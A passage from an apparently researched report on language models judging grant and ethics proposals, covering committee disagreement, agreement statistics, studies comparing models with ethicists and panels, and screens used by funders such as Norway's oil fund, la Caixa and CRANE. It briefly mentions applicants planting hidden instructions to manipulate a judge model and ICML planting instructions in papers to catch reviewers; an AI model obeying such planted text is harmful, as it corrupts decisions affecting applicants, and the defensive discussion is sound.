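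5. A human panel receives the result together with the application, makes the decision and records where it disagrees with the model.

An auditor could then confirm that the approved model judged the submitted application under the approved rules, and that nobody changed the answer afterwards. The log of suspicious text also records attempts at manipulation, even if the funder removes them before the model reads the application.

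The record can't show that the verdict was right. If the model overlooked the villages, its wrong verdict would still have a valid signature. Bicakci says the signature doesn't show whether the model is biased, whether the rules are good or whether the cleaning step caught every planted instruction. The system also depends on the processor's manufacturer, and it slows the model down by an amount each agency would have to measure. There are no test results yet. Bicakci adds that an agency which keeps its own list of approved models and rules has a conflict of interest, so an independent body should hold that list.

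The design also keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write their proposals to suit the model. That may be reasonable for scientific merit, but it is much harder to defend for an ethical policy. Applicants need to know what a funder forbids before they spend months on a proposal, and they can't contest a rejection based on a rule they can't see. Secrecy also wouldn't stop most of the attacks described here, which didn't require knowing the judge's prompt. A funder could publish the full policy and keep only the prompt and the details of its detection methods private.

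## Comparisons with human ethics reviewers and funding panels

Even if a judge model gives consistent verdicts and is unaffected by planted instructions, it may not refuse the same proposals as a review panel, the group of people who would otherwise decide (such as an ethics committee). The natural test is to give both the same proposals and count how often they agree. This treats the panel's decision as the right answer, although ethics committees often reach different decisions on the same application.

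### How often ethics committees disagree

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to 12 UK research ethics committees, whose members didn't know about the experiment (*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*). The application described a real trial in premature babies that would compare stopping milk feeds during a blood transfusion with continuing them, both of which doctors already do. Consent was controversial because each baby would take part unless the parents opted out. Nine committees eventually approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

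The Health Research Authority, which oversees these committees, also runs exercises in which many committees review the same past application. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed the minutes from two of these exercises. The last column of the table gives the chance that two committees picked at random from the group reached different outcomes.

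| Application | Committees | More favorable outcome | Refused | Chance that two committees differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies during transfusions | 12 | 9 approved | 3 | 41% |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for changes | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share a parent's bed | 20 | 15 asked for changes | 5 | 39% |

The committees' reasons varied even more than their decisions. Trace and Kolstoe sorted everything the committees discussed into topics and calculated what share of each committee's topics came up in more than half of the committees. The average was 23% for the herbal medicine trial, 35% for the sleep boxes and 32% for the feeding trial. So a typical committee mostly raised topics that most other committees did not mention. In the herbal medicine exercise, the minutes didn't make clear why six committees refused the study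 when nine others only asked for changes.

National guidance doesn't necessarily make ethics review consistent. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* (2019) describes an EU-funded study of the genetics of sepsis. Local institutions in Italy and Israel interpreted their national guidance differently, and only some of the centers that wanted to join could do so. Two funding panels could likewise apply the same written policy differently.

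These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement over ordinary applications. Gale and colleagues deliberately included four features that a committee might object to, and 61 of the 88 invited committees chose not to take part. In the two official exercises, the committees couldn't question the researchers, whose answers might have settled some of the concerns.

The figures still limit what a comparison with one committee can show. If three quarters of committees would approve an application, no model can match a randomly chosen committee more than 75% of the time. A program that approves everything would reach 75%, while a second committee would match the first only about 60% of the time. A model with no judgment can therefore agree with a committee more often than another committee would.

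Committees can also go back to the applicant before deciding, which a judge model with only two verdicts cannot do. Eleven of the 12 committees in Gale and colleagues' experiment asked for changes to the documents, and most of the approvals came after an exchange of letters. A funder that wants its judge model to behave like a committee should let it return a question for the applicant.

### Why raw agreement misleads

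Suppose a panel and a judge model assess the same 100 proposals. Each refuses 5, but they have only one refusal in common.

| | Model approves | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Panel approves | 91 | 4 |
| Panel refuses | 4 | 1 |

The model and the panel refuse proposals at the same rate and agree on 92 proposals, but only one of those is a refusal. The model approves four of the five proposals that the panel would refuse, and it refuses four that the panel would approve.

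The agreement is so high because both approve nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach if each refused 5% of proposals at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Two raters who each refused 5% of proposals at random would both refuse a given proposal with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both approve it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.905. With observed agreement of 0.92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

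Kappa also has problems when refusals are rare. In the example, a second shared refusal would raise it from 0.16 to 0.37, and a third would raise it to 0.58, so 100 proposals are far too few for a reliable figure. Kappa also changes with the base rate. The invented model from the earlier calculations, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly labels 5% of acceptable proposals, has a kappa against a perfect panel of 0.40 when 2% of proposals break the policy and 0.82 when 20% do. A funder should therefore publish all four counts in the table, so that anyone can calculate kappa, sensitivity and specificity.

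A low kappa may also be normal between human panels. The committee exercises can't show how closely panels agree across proposals, because each used a single application, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that one proposal in ten is as divisive as the feeding trial, that each panel independently refuses a quarter of these, and that no panel refuses any of the rest. Two such panels would agree on 96% of all proposals, but their kappa would be only 0.23. A funder therefore can't tell whether a judge model with a kappa of 0.2 is nearly useless or about as good as a second human panel without knowing how closely such a panel would agree with the first on the same proposals. The funder could find out by having two panels judge a sample independently before comparing either with the model.

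### What the ethics-review studies tested

Most studies of language models in ethics review test easier tasks than deciding whether to refuse approval. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested whether models could check documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot each answered 32 standard queries about participant information sheets, which came from six clinical trials and had to meet the Health Research Authority's standards. Two reviewers graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated 77.6% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. Claude also made up the least information.

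In a simpler exercise with mock Japanese trial documents, GPT-4o identified the study design correctly every time and the research objectives 80% of the time.

These models date from 2024, so their scores and rankings are outdated. The type of task is still relevant because a funder's policy can contain similar checks. For example, anyone can look up whether an animal ethics committee's approval is attached to the ferret application, but they can't look up whether the ferrets' suffering is acceptable.

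Spotting ethical problems that nobody has listed in advance is harder than checking a document. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) examines how two trained ethicists and two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reviewed the same research proposal. The proposal was to collect YouTube and TikTok videos made by or for young girls about beauty products. Each model reviewed the 1,700-word proposal five times, with nearly the same instructions as the ethicists.

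One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but they had only three in common: biased data, privacy and the vulnerability of children. All ten model reports included those three. On average, the GPT-4o and Claude reports each covered about six of the second ethicist's ten issues, while the first ethicist covered three. By this measure the models were closer to the second ethicist than the first ethicist was, although the comparison favors the models because they wrote longer lists.

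The first ethicist asked whether a study of public videos counted as research on human subjects, which affects what oversight it needs. This question appeared in none of the ten model reports. Bias in the choice of subjects came up in every GPT-4o run and in no Claude run, so a funder who relied on a single model could miss the same issue every time.

Both models listed six to nine issues per report and averaged 7.6. Hey and colleagues suspect that these counts reflect the usual length of a model's answer more than the ethics of the proposal. If so, a harmless proposal would get a list of about the same length, and the number of issues would be useless as a measure of harm.

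The proposal had already passed ethics review at its own institution, where staff checked the precautions and exempted it from further review. A funder that treated every issue a model raised as a violation would have refused an acceptable project ten times out of ten. Hey and colleagues present the models as a way for researchers to improve a draft, and never asked the models for a verdict.

Grohmann (2025) built a tool for the same purpose, *EthicAlly*. A researcher in the social sciences or humanities enters a proposal, a field and a country, and Claude Sonnet 4 returns a report within a minute. The report covers principles that every study must respect, such as informed consent and confidentiality, and others that apply only to some, such as cultural sensitivity. It also suggests improvements and scores the proposal's ethical risk from 1 to 5.

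Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee, designed the tool only for applicants and rejects using it to automate committee decisions. Applicants can ignore an unjustified warning, but if a funder refused every application that scored 4 or above, a mistaken score could lose them the money.

No published experiment seems to have had a judge model and an ethics committee decide whether to refuse the same large set of proposals. The closest case is the dispute over US humanities grants, in which agency staff and ChatGPT assessed the same awards. Such an experiment would be difficult because rejected applications are usually confidential and committees ask for changes far more often than they refuse. But a funder with a few hundred old decisions could run one privately, and would learn more about its own judge model than from any of the studies above.

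Newer models have at least been compared with experts on scientific merit. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (2026), ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 160 research abstracts. They agreed moderately with human experts, but much less on subjective criteria. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, which fits the earlier evidence that judge models share errors. "Harm" is surely a subjective criterion when a policy doesn't define it, which is another reason to define it.

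### Fit with a funding call

Funding agencies have more data than ethics committees, but their decisions mostly concern whether a project suits a call or is good science. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compares a screening committee's decisions with the results of two automatic methods, one based on hand-picked keyword lists and the other on a language model. The committee had screened 959 proposals to an Indian national program that favored policy research over technology research, sending 323 to expert review and rejecting 636.

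| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, of the 323 that the committee selected | 255 (78.95%) | 148 (45.82%) |
| Kept, of the 636 that the committee rejected | 115 (18%) | 96 (15%) |
| Accuracy | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from these counts | 0.59 | 0.33 |

The language model rejected more than half of the proposals the committee wanted. Its accuracy was 71.7%, only 5.4 percentage points above the 66.3% that a program would have reached by rejecting everything.

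This is a poor result for that system but weak evidence about language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model. They also added fixed rules to the model's method that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, and those rules may have caused some of the wrong rejections. Both methods received only each proposal's stated objectives, but the keyword lists also contained the team's knowledge of what the program wanted. The team reports no separate set of proposals for testing, so it is unclear whether they had adjusted the lists to suit these 959.

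Keywords are also better suited to identifying a project's topic than to judging its harm. A proposal about policy will usually contain words like "governance" and "regulation", since the applicants want the committee to notice the fit. Applicants with a harmful project have an incentive to avoid words that reveal the harm, as when the backers of a dam that would displace people write only of "resettlement".

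The study's argument about screening errors does apply to ethical refusals. Nagarajappa and colleagues point out that experts can still reject a weak proposal that passes the first screen, but they never see a good one that fails it. An automatic ethical refusal at this stage is just as final. If a person later checks every surviving proposal for harm, the first screen should be lenient. If nobody does, leniency is dangerous because the screen is also the last chance to catch a violation.

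The experiment also shows why a funder should try a keyword list before a judge model. The team could trace each keyword decision to a word on a list and correct the list if the decision was wrong. A judge model's verdicts are harder to explain, so the model isn't worth using unless it beats such a list on the funder's own past cases.

### Scientific merit

The largest comparison with funding panels is *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained 2,267 applications to two British public funders, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences, along with expert reviewers' scores. Applications that did well with the reviewers also had scores from panel members.

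The applications had to stay in a secure computing environment without internet access, so the team used six small or medium-sized open-weight models. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with slightly different prompts, and the team averaged the scores. They then measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Average rank correlation | Reviewers | Panel members |
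|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Model with one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Model with the average of several people | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The model does slightly worse than an individual reviewer, with a correlation of 0.19 against 0.24. The 0.26 in the bottom row is a correlation with the average of several reviewers, which contains less noise than a single reviewer's score and so produces higher correlations. Comparing it with the 0.24 in the top row would therefore overstate the model's performance.

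The model was much further behind the panel members. However, the panel members, unlike the model, saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably accounts for some of their agreement with each other.

None of these correlations is high. If the reviewers' average is correct, using the model to pick the better of two applications would give the right answer between 57% and 61% of the time. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one reviewer in the first round or help to identify the weakest applications for early rejection. Their correlations allow a rough check of the first idea. One reviewer's score predicts another's with a correlation of 0.24. Averaging the first reviewer's score with the model's should raise this to about 0.28, while averaging it with a third reviewer's should raise it to about 0.31. The model therefore adds roughly half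 as much as another person would, at almost no cost. This is a decent reason to use it as an extra opinion, but not to let it reject applications alone.

An earlier, smaller study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found similar results when it compared several open-weight models with experts on Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' and 0.34 with one another's. Thelwall and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B did better with only the title and summary (0.33) than with the full text (0.24), although with 142 applications that gap could be due to chance.

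In the British study, the prompt included ethics among the criteria for the models to assess, but the team had received only the vision and approach sections of each application. The models therefore scored ethics without seeing the ethics section, so the results don't show how well they would have judged it. A funder could easily make the same mistake if its software passed on only part of an application, and nobody would notice from the scores.

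The models' scores also varied less than the reviewers'. On a scale from 1 to 6, the standard deviation was about 0.8 for the reviewers and about 0.3 for Gemma, whose average score was higher. This hardly matters for grants, because the funder can rank the applications and fund as many as the budget allows. An ethical policy has no such quota, so a funder who ranks by apparent harm must still choose a threshold.

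These models are modest by the standards of late 2026, and Thelwall and colleagues chose the main one in 2025. A more capable model might well do better. But confidentiality rules forced this choice, and many funders have the same rules. The reviewers also correlate with each other at only 0.24, which leaves little consistent judgment for any model to match.

### The case for model-assisted ethics review

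Disagreement among committees is one of the main arguments for giving them a language model. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, argue that research ethics committees (called institutional review boards, or IRBs, in the United States) are slow, understaffed and inconsistent, and often have no searchable record of their past decisions. They propose training a model on ethics guidance and one committee's decisions, and connecting it to a database of that committee's precedents and local rules.

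Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies of a language model that would check whether applications are complete, write a preliminary report, find precedents during meetings and warn the committee when a proposed decision contradicts an earlier one. People would make the difficult judgments and the final decision. The paper presents no test results of its own.

The warning about precedents is probably the most useful idea for a funder. A panel that refused one dam because villagers would lose their homes, and is about to approve another that would also displace villagers, would have to explain the difference. But the warning only makes each panel consistent with its own past decisions. If one ethics committee has always rejected opt-out consent and another has always accepted it, models trained on their records will preserve the disagreement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that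 their proposal may not produce uniform decisions across committees, especially in social research, where risks such as reputational damage are hard to measure.

Another argument for using language models is that some places have no suitable committee. Grohmann writes that Austrian law doesn't require ethics review for social science, so researchers who want a review often can't get one. Joel Seah, who co-wrote *Chat-IRB?*, makes a similar case for poorer countries in a reply to Moodley and colleagues, which is discussed in SPIRIT's interview with Seah. The reply presents such models as a way to build up local review and protect against "ethics dumping", the practice of moving research to places with weaker oversight.

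Many small funders have nobody on staff who checks proposals for harm. For them the realistic alternative to a judge model is no check at all, so even a mediocre model that flags proposals for a closer look could prevent some harm. The argument doesn't extend to automatic refusals. A mediocre model would wrongly refuse some proposals, which would be a new kind of error for a funder that has never refused anyone on ethical grounds.

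### Objections and replies

The most common worry is that people will stop thinking for themselves. Committee members who receive a fluent report before a meeting may assume the hard work is done, and over the years they may lose the skill to do it. To prevent this, Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend training, reminders that the model can be wrong, and clear rules for when human judgment takes precedence.

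Reminders seem too weak, since people quickly learn to skip a warning that appears on every page. It would be safer for each member to record a provisional decision before opening the model's report. That would also protect the audit that Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose, in which the institution compares the model's recommendations with the committee's final decisions and retrains the model on the differences. If members simply follow the model, the audit will show near-perfect agreement even though the human check has failed. Provisional decisions avoid this problem because members make them before seeing the report.

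A model trained on past decisions may also inherit their biases. Grohmann gives the example of biomedical committees that some social scientists suspect of prejudice against interviews and fieldwork. A model trained on those committees' records would learn the prejudice as if it were a standard. Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that developers can test for bias and correct it, with feedback from a wide range of people, but this works only for biases that somebody has thought to look for. Still, a model is easier to test than a committee. A funder can submit the same proposal twice, changing only the research method or the applicant's country, and repeat this hundreds of times. Gale and colleagues needed a national authority's cooperation to submit one application to committees twelve times.

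Some critics object to the loss of deliberation. Ethics review involves weighing one person's rights against another's benefit, and handing over any part of that work may look like abandoning a moral responsibility. *Chat-IRB?* replies that a model trained on a committee's past work learns from examples of human empathy and judgment. This is the least convincing of the replies, because the records contain only what a committee decided and some of what it said. Trace and Kolstoe found that even official minutes can leave the reason for a refusal unclear, and a new kind of project may have no precedent. But the objection assumes that real committees deliberate well, and the varied reasons in those minutes give some cause to doubt that.

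Seah argues in conference slides that many committees lack ethicists and moral philosophers, so a model might help with the substance of a decision as well as the routine work. The lack of human expertise is a problem, but it doesn't show that a model has that expertise. It also makes a model's mistakes harder to catch, because a committee without an ethicist is less able to recognize a bad ethical argument.

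Accountability is harder to settle. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, Brian Earp, a co-author of *Chat-IRB?*, asks who is ultimately responsible if a model misses something important. Keeping the final decision with people formally answers this, but someone who signs off fifty approvals in an afternoon can't have examined them all. Thelwall and colleagues add that British funding councils now largely leave decisions to academic reviewers and panels, so a larger role for models would move responsibility from the academics to the councils. A funder that adopts a judge model should likewise accept responsibility for its verdicts and name a member of staff who answers for them, including the approvals.

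Commercial pressure could undermine any of these safeguards. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports that critics fear commercial ethics boards would use models to put speed ahead of thoroughness. Supporters expect reviewers to spend less time on errors and omissions and more on difficult cases. Which happens depends on whether managers keep the same number of reviewers after adopting a model.

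Disagreement is particularly sharp over animal research. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (2026) argues that generative AI could help animal ethics committees only with standard wording and formatting. A British official letter on *Generative AI in animals in science*, however, lists initial screening of license applications against set criteria as a possible future use. The two positions are closer than they seem if the screening only checks that an application includes a required statement, such as how the researchers will relieve pain, but they conflict if it also judges whether the plan for pain relief is good enough.

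That dispute matters to funders even if they never use a model to judge harm to animals. Rule 3 of the longer policy relies on an animal ethics committee's approval as a human judgment of the ferret trial. If the committee had left that judgment to a model, its approval would not be the human judgment the rule relies on. A funder with such a rule could ask committees whether they used a model and for which parts of the review.

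## Systems in use at funds and funding agencies

Norway's oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, uses language models to look for signs of harm in the companies it invests in. The fund is worth about $2.2 trillion and holds shares in around 7,200 companies, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*, so its staff could hardly research every company by hand.

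### Norway's first-day screen

Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, introduced the system in 2025. It works in four steps:

1. On the day a company enters the equity portfolio, language models scan public information about it, including sources that commercial data vendors don't usually cover.
2. If a risk turns up under one of the fund's key themes, the model searches further and writes a summary.
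3. Within 24 hours of the purchase, the system flags any possible links to, for example, forced labor, corruption or fraud.
4. Staff review the information before they decide whether to sell the shares or take other action.

The fund already owns the shares when it receives the flag. That probably matters little for a small stake in a listed company, because the fund can sell the shares. A grant for a dam is much harder to get back once construction has begun, so a funder would have to finish the same check before signing the agreement.

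Another difference from a judge model in a grant program is that these models read what other people have published about a company, so the company can't hide a damaging fact by leaving it out of an application. But the models can't find what nobody has published. The fund considers the tools particularly valuable for smaller companies in emerging markets, where the only coverage may be in local-language media. However, the least is published about these companies, and a false story in a small newspaper may be hard to check.

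The fund sells these shares for financial reasons, so its screen isn't quite a judge model. The fund treats forced labor as a risk that could cost shareholders money, whereas an ethical policy would bar forced labor even if it were profitable.

### Gains without error rates

The fund reports that in "multiple instances" it avoided potential losses by selling shares before the wider market reacted to the problem, but it doesn't give the number of sales or the amount saved. According to its annual report, staying out of a consumer goods company in 2024 earned the fund 52 million kroner relative to the market in 2025, and selling a steel producer in 2018 had earned it 115 million by 2025. The fund made both decisions before it used language models, so they aren't evidence for the new screen.

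The overall return from risk-based sales doesn't help much either, because it mostly reflects older decisions. The fund has made 633 such decisions since 2012, only 58 of them in 2025. The sales lowered the equity portfolio's return by 0.04 percentage points in 2025 and have raised it by 0.68 points in total since 2012.

The fund also reports what came of its risk monitoring in 2025. The last column is calculated from its counts.

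| Type of monitoring | Companies analyzed | Sold or not bought | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies about to enter the benchmark index | 423 | 17 | 4.0% |
| Quarterly check of the index and portfolio | 695 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Daily news | 200 | 18 | 9.0% |
| Studies of risky markets and sectors | 281 | 22 | 7.8% |

The table doesn't separate the language models' flags from other warnings, so the last column can't be read as the share of the models' alarms that were correct. A company that the fund analyzed and kept also wasn't necessarily a false alarm. The fund started or continued talks with 73 companies as a result of its monitoring, and some of those presumably had real problems.

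The fund's account of the screen leaves out how many companies the models flagged, how many flags staff dismissed, and how many harmful companies the models missed. Without those numbers, an outsider may not be able to tell a good screen from a useless one. Suppose that 1,000 companies enter a portfolio and 20 of them have a serious hidden problem. A screen as accurate as the model in the running example would catch 18 of them, while a program that flagged 200 companies at random would catch 4 on average. An investor using either one could truthfully say that the screen flagged companies within a day, that staff reviewed every flag, and that the investor sold its shares in several companies before the market noticed their problems.

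The Norwegian fund's screen is surely better than random, because its staff have to read what it flags and would probably stop using a tool that wasted most of their time. Their continued use is some evidence about how often the screen raises false alarms, but not about how often it misses harms.

The fund could estimate both errors, false alarms and missed harms, from records it probably has. It could publish the number of flags and the share that staff dismissed. For each company it later sold over bad conduct, it could also check whether the first-day screen had flagged the problem. This would give a minimum count of missed harms, though some of the problems may have begun after the purchase.

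The disclosure shows that a harmful company the models don't flag stays in the portfolio until the daily or quarterly monitoring detects it, if it ever does.

### The Council on Ethics

Until November 2025, the fund had a separate procedure for dropping companies on ethical grounds. The Council on Ethics, an independent body whose members the Ministry of Finance appoints, recommended companies to exclude or place under observation, and the central bank's executive board decided. Norges Bank Investment Management made the recommendations under the coal criterion. In 2025 the bank announced the exclusion of 10 companies and put three under observation.

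Some of the criteria concern products, such as certain weapons, tobacco and coal, and others concern conduct, including severe environmental damage and serious human rights violations. A language model could probably apply most of the product criteria well, since whether a company makes cigarettes is a matter of fact. The conduct criteria depend on words like "severe" and "serious", so they raise the same difficulty as "harm life".

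The human procedure was much slower than the first-day screen. In 2024 the council made a recommendation on Bolloré and Compagnie de l'Odet, and the board opened a dialogue with the two companies about abuses including sexual violence and labor rights violations. The board excluded them in 2025. The procedure also allowed outcomes other than exclusion or clearance. When the council warned of severe environmental damage from a bauxite mine in the Brazilian Amazon, the board pressed the owners, Rio Tinto and South32, for improvements, and fund staff visited the mine.

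Ethical exclusions are also easier to challenge. The fund publishes a list of the companies it has excluded, but its annual report identifies the steel producer and the consumer goods company only by industry. A company whose shares the fund sells after a language model flags it may never learn why, and so have no chance to point out an error.

The fund's returns suggest that a screen for financial risk could only partly replace an ethical one. Exclusions for conduct have raised the benchmark's cumulative return by about 1.10 percentage points, while exclusions for products have lowered it by about 3.51 points, mainly because weapons manufacturers did well. A financial screen may therefore catch some of the companies that the conduct criteria would bar, but it would probably not flag a profitable maker of missile sensors.

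In November 2025, the government appointed a committee to review the ethical rules, and the ministry issued temporary guidelines. Norges Bank may no longer exclude companies on ethical grounds or place them under observation, though it may reverse earlier decisions. The council still monitors the portfolio, and it can tell the bank where to use its influence as a shareholder and recommend reversals. The fund can still sell its shares for financial reasons, so it can drop a company linked to forced labor if it considers the link a financial risk. This is the only procedure that can still remove a company for its conduct, and it uses the language models' output.

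The temporary guidelines apply until a new framework is ready. The committee had until October 15, 2026 to report. Its proposal to give Norges Bank more of the follow-up work doesn't change the rules by itself, but if the government accepts it, the first-day screen could also become the first stage of ethical review. Harms the screen misses would then matter more than they do now.

The council's past cases would be a good test for such a screen. The fund could run its models on every company the council has judged and count how often the results match the council's decisions. It would have to restrict the search to material from before each decision, because otherwise the models would find news of the exclusion.

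### Published counts at la Caixa

A Spanish foundation has disclosed more about its screen than the Norwegian fund has, although the screen judges scientific merit and not harm. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe how the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona piloted an algorithm that looks for immature proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the counts for the foundation's 2025 round of biomedical grants, in which it used three algorithms trained on past applications:

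| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Received | 714 |
| Flagged by the algorithms | 122 |
| Restored after a human check | 46 |
| Rejected before peer review | 76 |
| Sent to peer review | 638 |
| Funded | 34 |

People overturned 38% of the flags, so they didn't just copy the algorithms' verdicts. Automatic rejection would have denied 46 applicants a review that somebody thought they deserved.

Bouzón-Arnáiz, of the foundation, says the 76 removed proposals had "no chance of being finally selected". We can't confirm this from the counts, because nobody sent those proposals to peer review. Only 5.3% of the reviewed proposals won funding, so if the 76 had been of similar quality, about four of them would have been funded.

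The 46 restored proposals offer a partial test, because they did go to peer review. But even if none of them won a grant, that could be chance, since 46 ordinary proposals would all fail about 8% of the time. They are also the flagged proposals that people considered the best. A better test would send a random sample of flagged proposals to reviewers who don't know about the flags, and repeat this over several rounds.

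A funder could publish the same counts for an ethical screen without revealing anything confidential. It would also need a sample of the proposals the screen didn't flag, since any missed harms would be among them.

### The CRANE triage

The algorithms at la Caixa only make suggestions, but in a British funding call in 2026, an AI tool rejected applications before any person had read them. The call came from CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that the University of Oxford leads with £6 million from a public research council, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. The call offered about £580,000 in total, with at most £50,000 per project. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on September 25 that the tool had rejected half of the proposals.

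This tool also judged merit. One of its seven assessment criteria was responsible research, which includes ethics and security risks, but there is no sign that it rejected anyone for breaking an ethical rule. A screen for rare violations should never reject as many proposals as this tool did. If 20 of 1,000 proposals break a policy, a judge model that refuses half of the 1,000 wrongly refuses at least 480. The case still shows how applicants learn that a model will judge them and what they can do about a rejection.

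CRANE (2026) did give notice in the call document it published in June: "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals." It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In slides from an online talk, CRANE (2026) repeated that AI tools might play a part in the evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations". The web page for the call, CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, described the topics, funding and dates but did not mention AI in the assessment.

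The notice told applicants that CRANE might use AI, but not that the AI's verdict could be final. An applicant who read about accountable reviewers would expect to have one, even though CRANE could argue that triage (a quick sort that decides which proposals get a full review) is a kind of initial assessment and that the panel did rank the remaining proposals. A funder that uses a judge model should tell applicants what happens after a "violates" verdict, including whether a person reads the proposal before it is refused.

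The call document doesn't set out a way to appeal and leaves the final funding decisions to CRANE's discretion. Public criticism led CRANE to reconsider the rejections. On October 5, ten days after the first story, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would review all the applications again.

Applicants who lose funding on ethical grounds probably couldn't count on the same rescue. Half of CRANE's applicants had been rejected in the same way, and they belonged to one research community, so they could easily act together. The 49 applicants falsely refused in the running example of 1,000 proposals would be scattered across fields, and each might think they were the only one. Few would want to announce that a funder had called their project harmful. So a formal appeal to a person, with a written reason for the refusal,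 matters more for ethical refusals than for rejections on merit.

Ethical refusals are easier to reverse in one respect. CRANE had a fixed budget, so restoring one proposal to the competition could take money from another, and the only fair remedy was to review everything again. Whether the dam violates a policy doesn't depend on the other applications, so a funder can correct that decision without reopening the rest, as long as it still has money to award.

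Applicants objected to the lack of human review, and that objection didn't depend on the tool's error rate. CRANE's retreat therefore doesn't show that the tool's decisions were poor. The reassessment could supply the error rate if CRANE published how many of the AI-rejected applications the human reviewers would fund. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and gave no result.

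UKRI, the network's parent funder, which oversees the British research councils, had planned to be more cautious. On September 10, it announced that it would explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that will compare the conclusions AI would have reached on past applications with the decisions people made. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a related project to test AI on funded and unfunded UKRI applications in several roles, including triaging weak proposals and acting as a third reviewer.

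It is right to test on old applications first, because a mistake in such a trial can't affect any applicant. But the trial measures agreement with past decisions, and Thelwall and colleagues found that human reviewers agree only weakly with one another. To test for harm, a funder would also need old applications that someone had judged against the ethical policy, and that judgment isn't recorded separately for most funding decisions.

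### The European Research Council's ban

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, bars reviewers from delegating any of the evaluation to AI and requires them to keep proposals confidential. These two principles are the basis of its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, dated March 23, 2026.

| A reviewer wants AI to | Allowed? |
|---|---|
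| Summarize a proposal instead of reading it in full | No, even on the reviewer's own computer |
| Assess the method or the novelty | No |
| Write a first draft of the review | No, even if the reviewer then revises it |
| Check whether a review misses important points | No |
| Search for information on the topic | Yes, without entering text from the proposal |
| Translate the review or correct its grammar | Yes, if this discloses no proposal text or personal data and adds no arguments |

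A reviewer who uploads a confidential proposal to ChatGPT discloses it to another company, which breaches data protection rules and may make the reviewer liable. Running an open-weight model on the reviewer's own machine avoids the disclosure, but the ERC still forbids using it to evaluate proposals.

The ERC has this rule because it considers understanding a proposal a core part of the reviewer's job. Someone who reads only a summary can't evaluate the work as the applicant described it. The ERC also holds that forming a judgment is a human responsibility, so a better model wouldn't change the rule. At UKRI, by contrast, a good result in the trial could lead to wider use.

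The guidelines mostly concern scientific merit. But they forbid reviewers from giving an AI system the task of "understanding or evaluating" a proposal, and this ban seems to cover assessing harm too.

The ERC's ban on using a model to check for missing points is the part of its rules that is hardest to defend for ethical review. In Hey and colleagues' comparison, the language models identified several concerns that one of the ethicists had missed. A reviewer who has already written a verdict might lose little by asking a model what else could go wrong. The ERC answers that deciding what is important is part of the judgment. It might add that reviewers who expect a second check will read less carefully, though having them record a provisional verdict first would limit that risk.

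The rule may also be hard to enforce, because the ERC can't see what reviewers do on their own computers. ICML's organizers caught rule-breaking reviewers by planting instructions in the submitted papers, but a funder that did the same would be altering applicants' documents and would presumably need their consent.

A ban on delegation also requires enough people to read everything. The ERC recruits reviewers for each proposal. The Norwegian fund can't do that for 7,200 companies, and without language models it would probably learn less about the small ones. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department is turning to AI to check the foreign connections of researchers it funds. This is a security check rather than a judgment of harm, but it could also miss violations. Experts warned that AI may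 misunderstand how research partnerships work and so hide real espionage unless people make the final judgment, which takes staff time the department is short of.

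## The court record on ChatGPT and the US humanities grants

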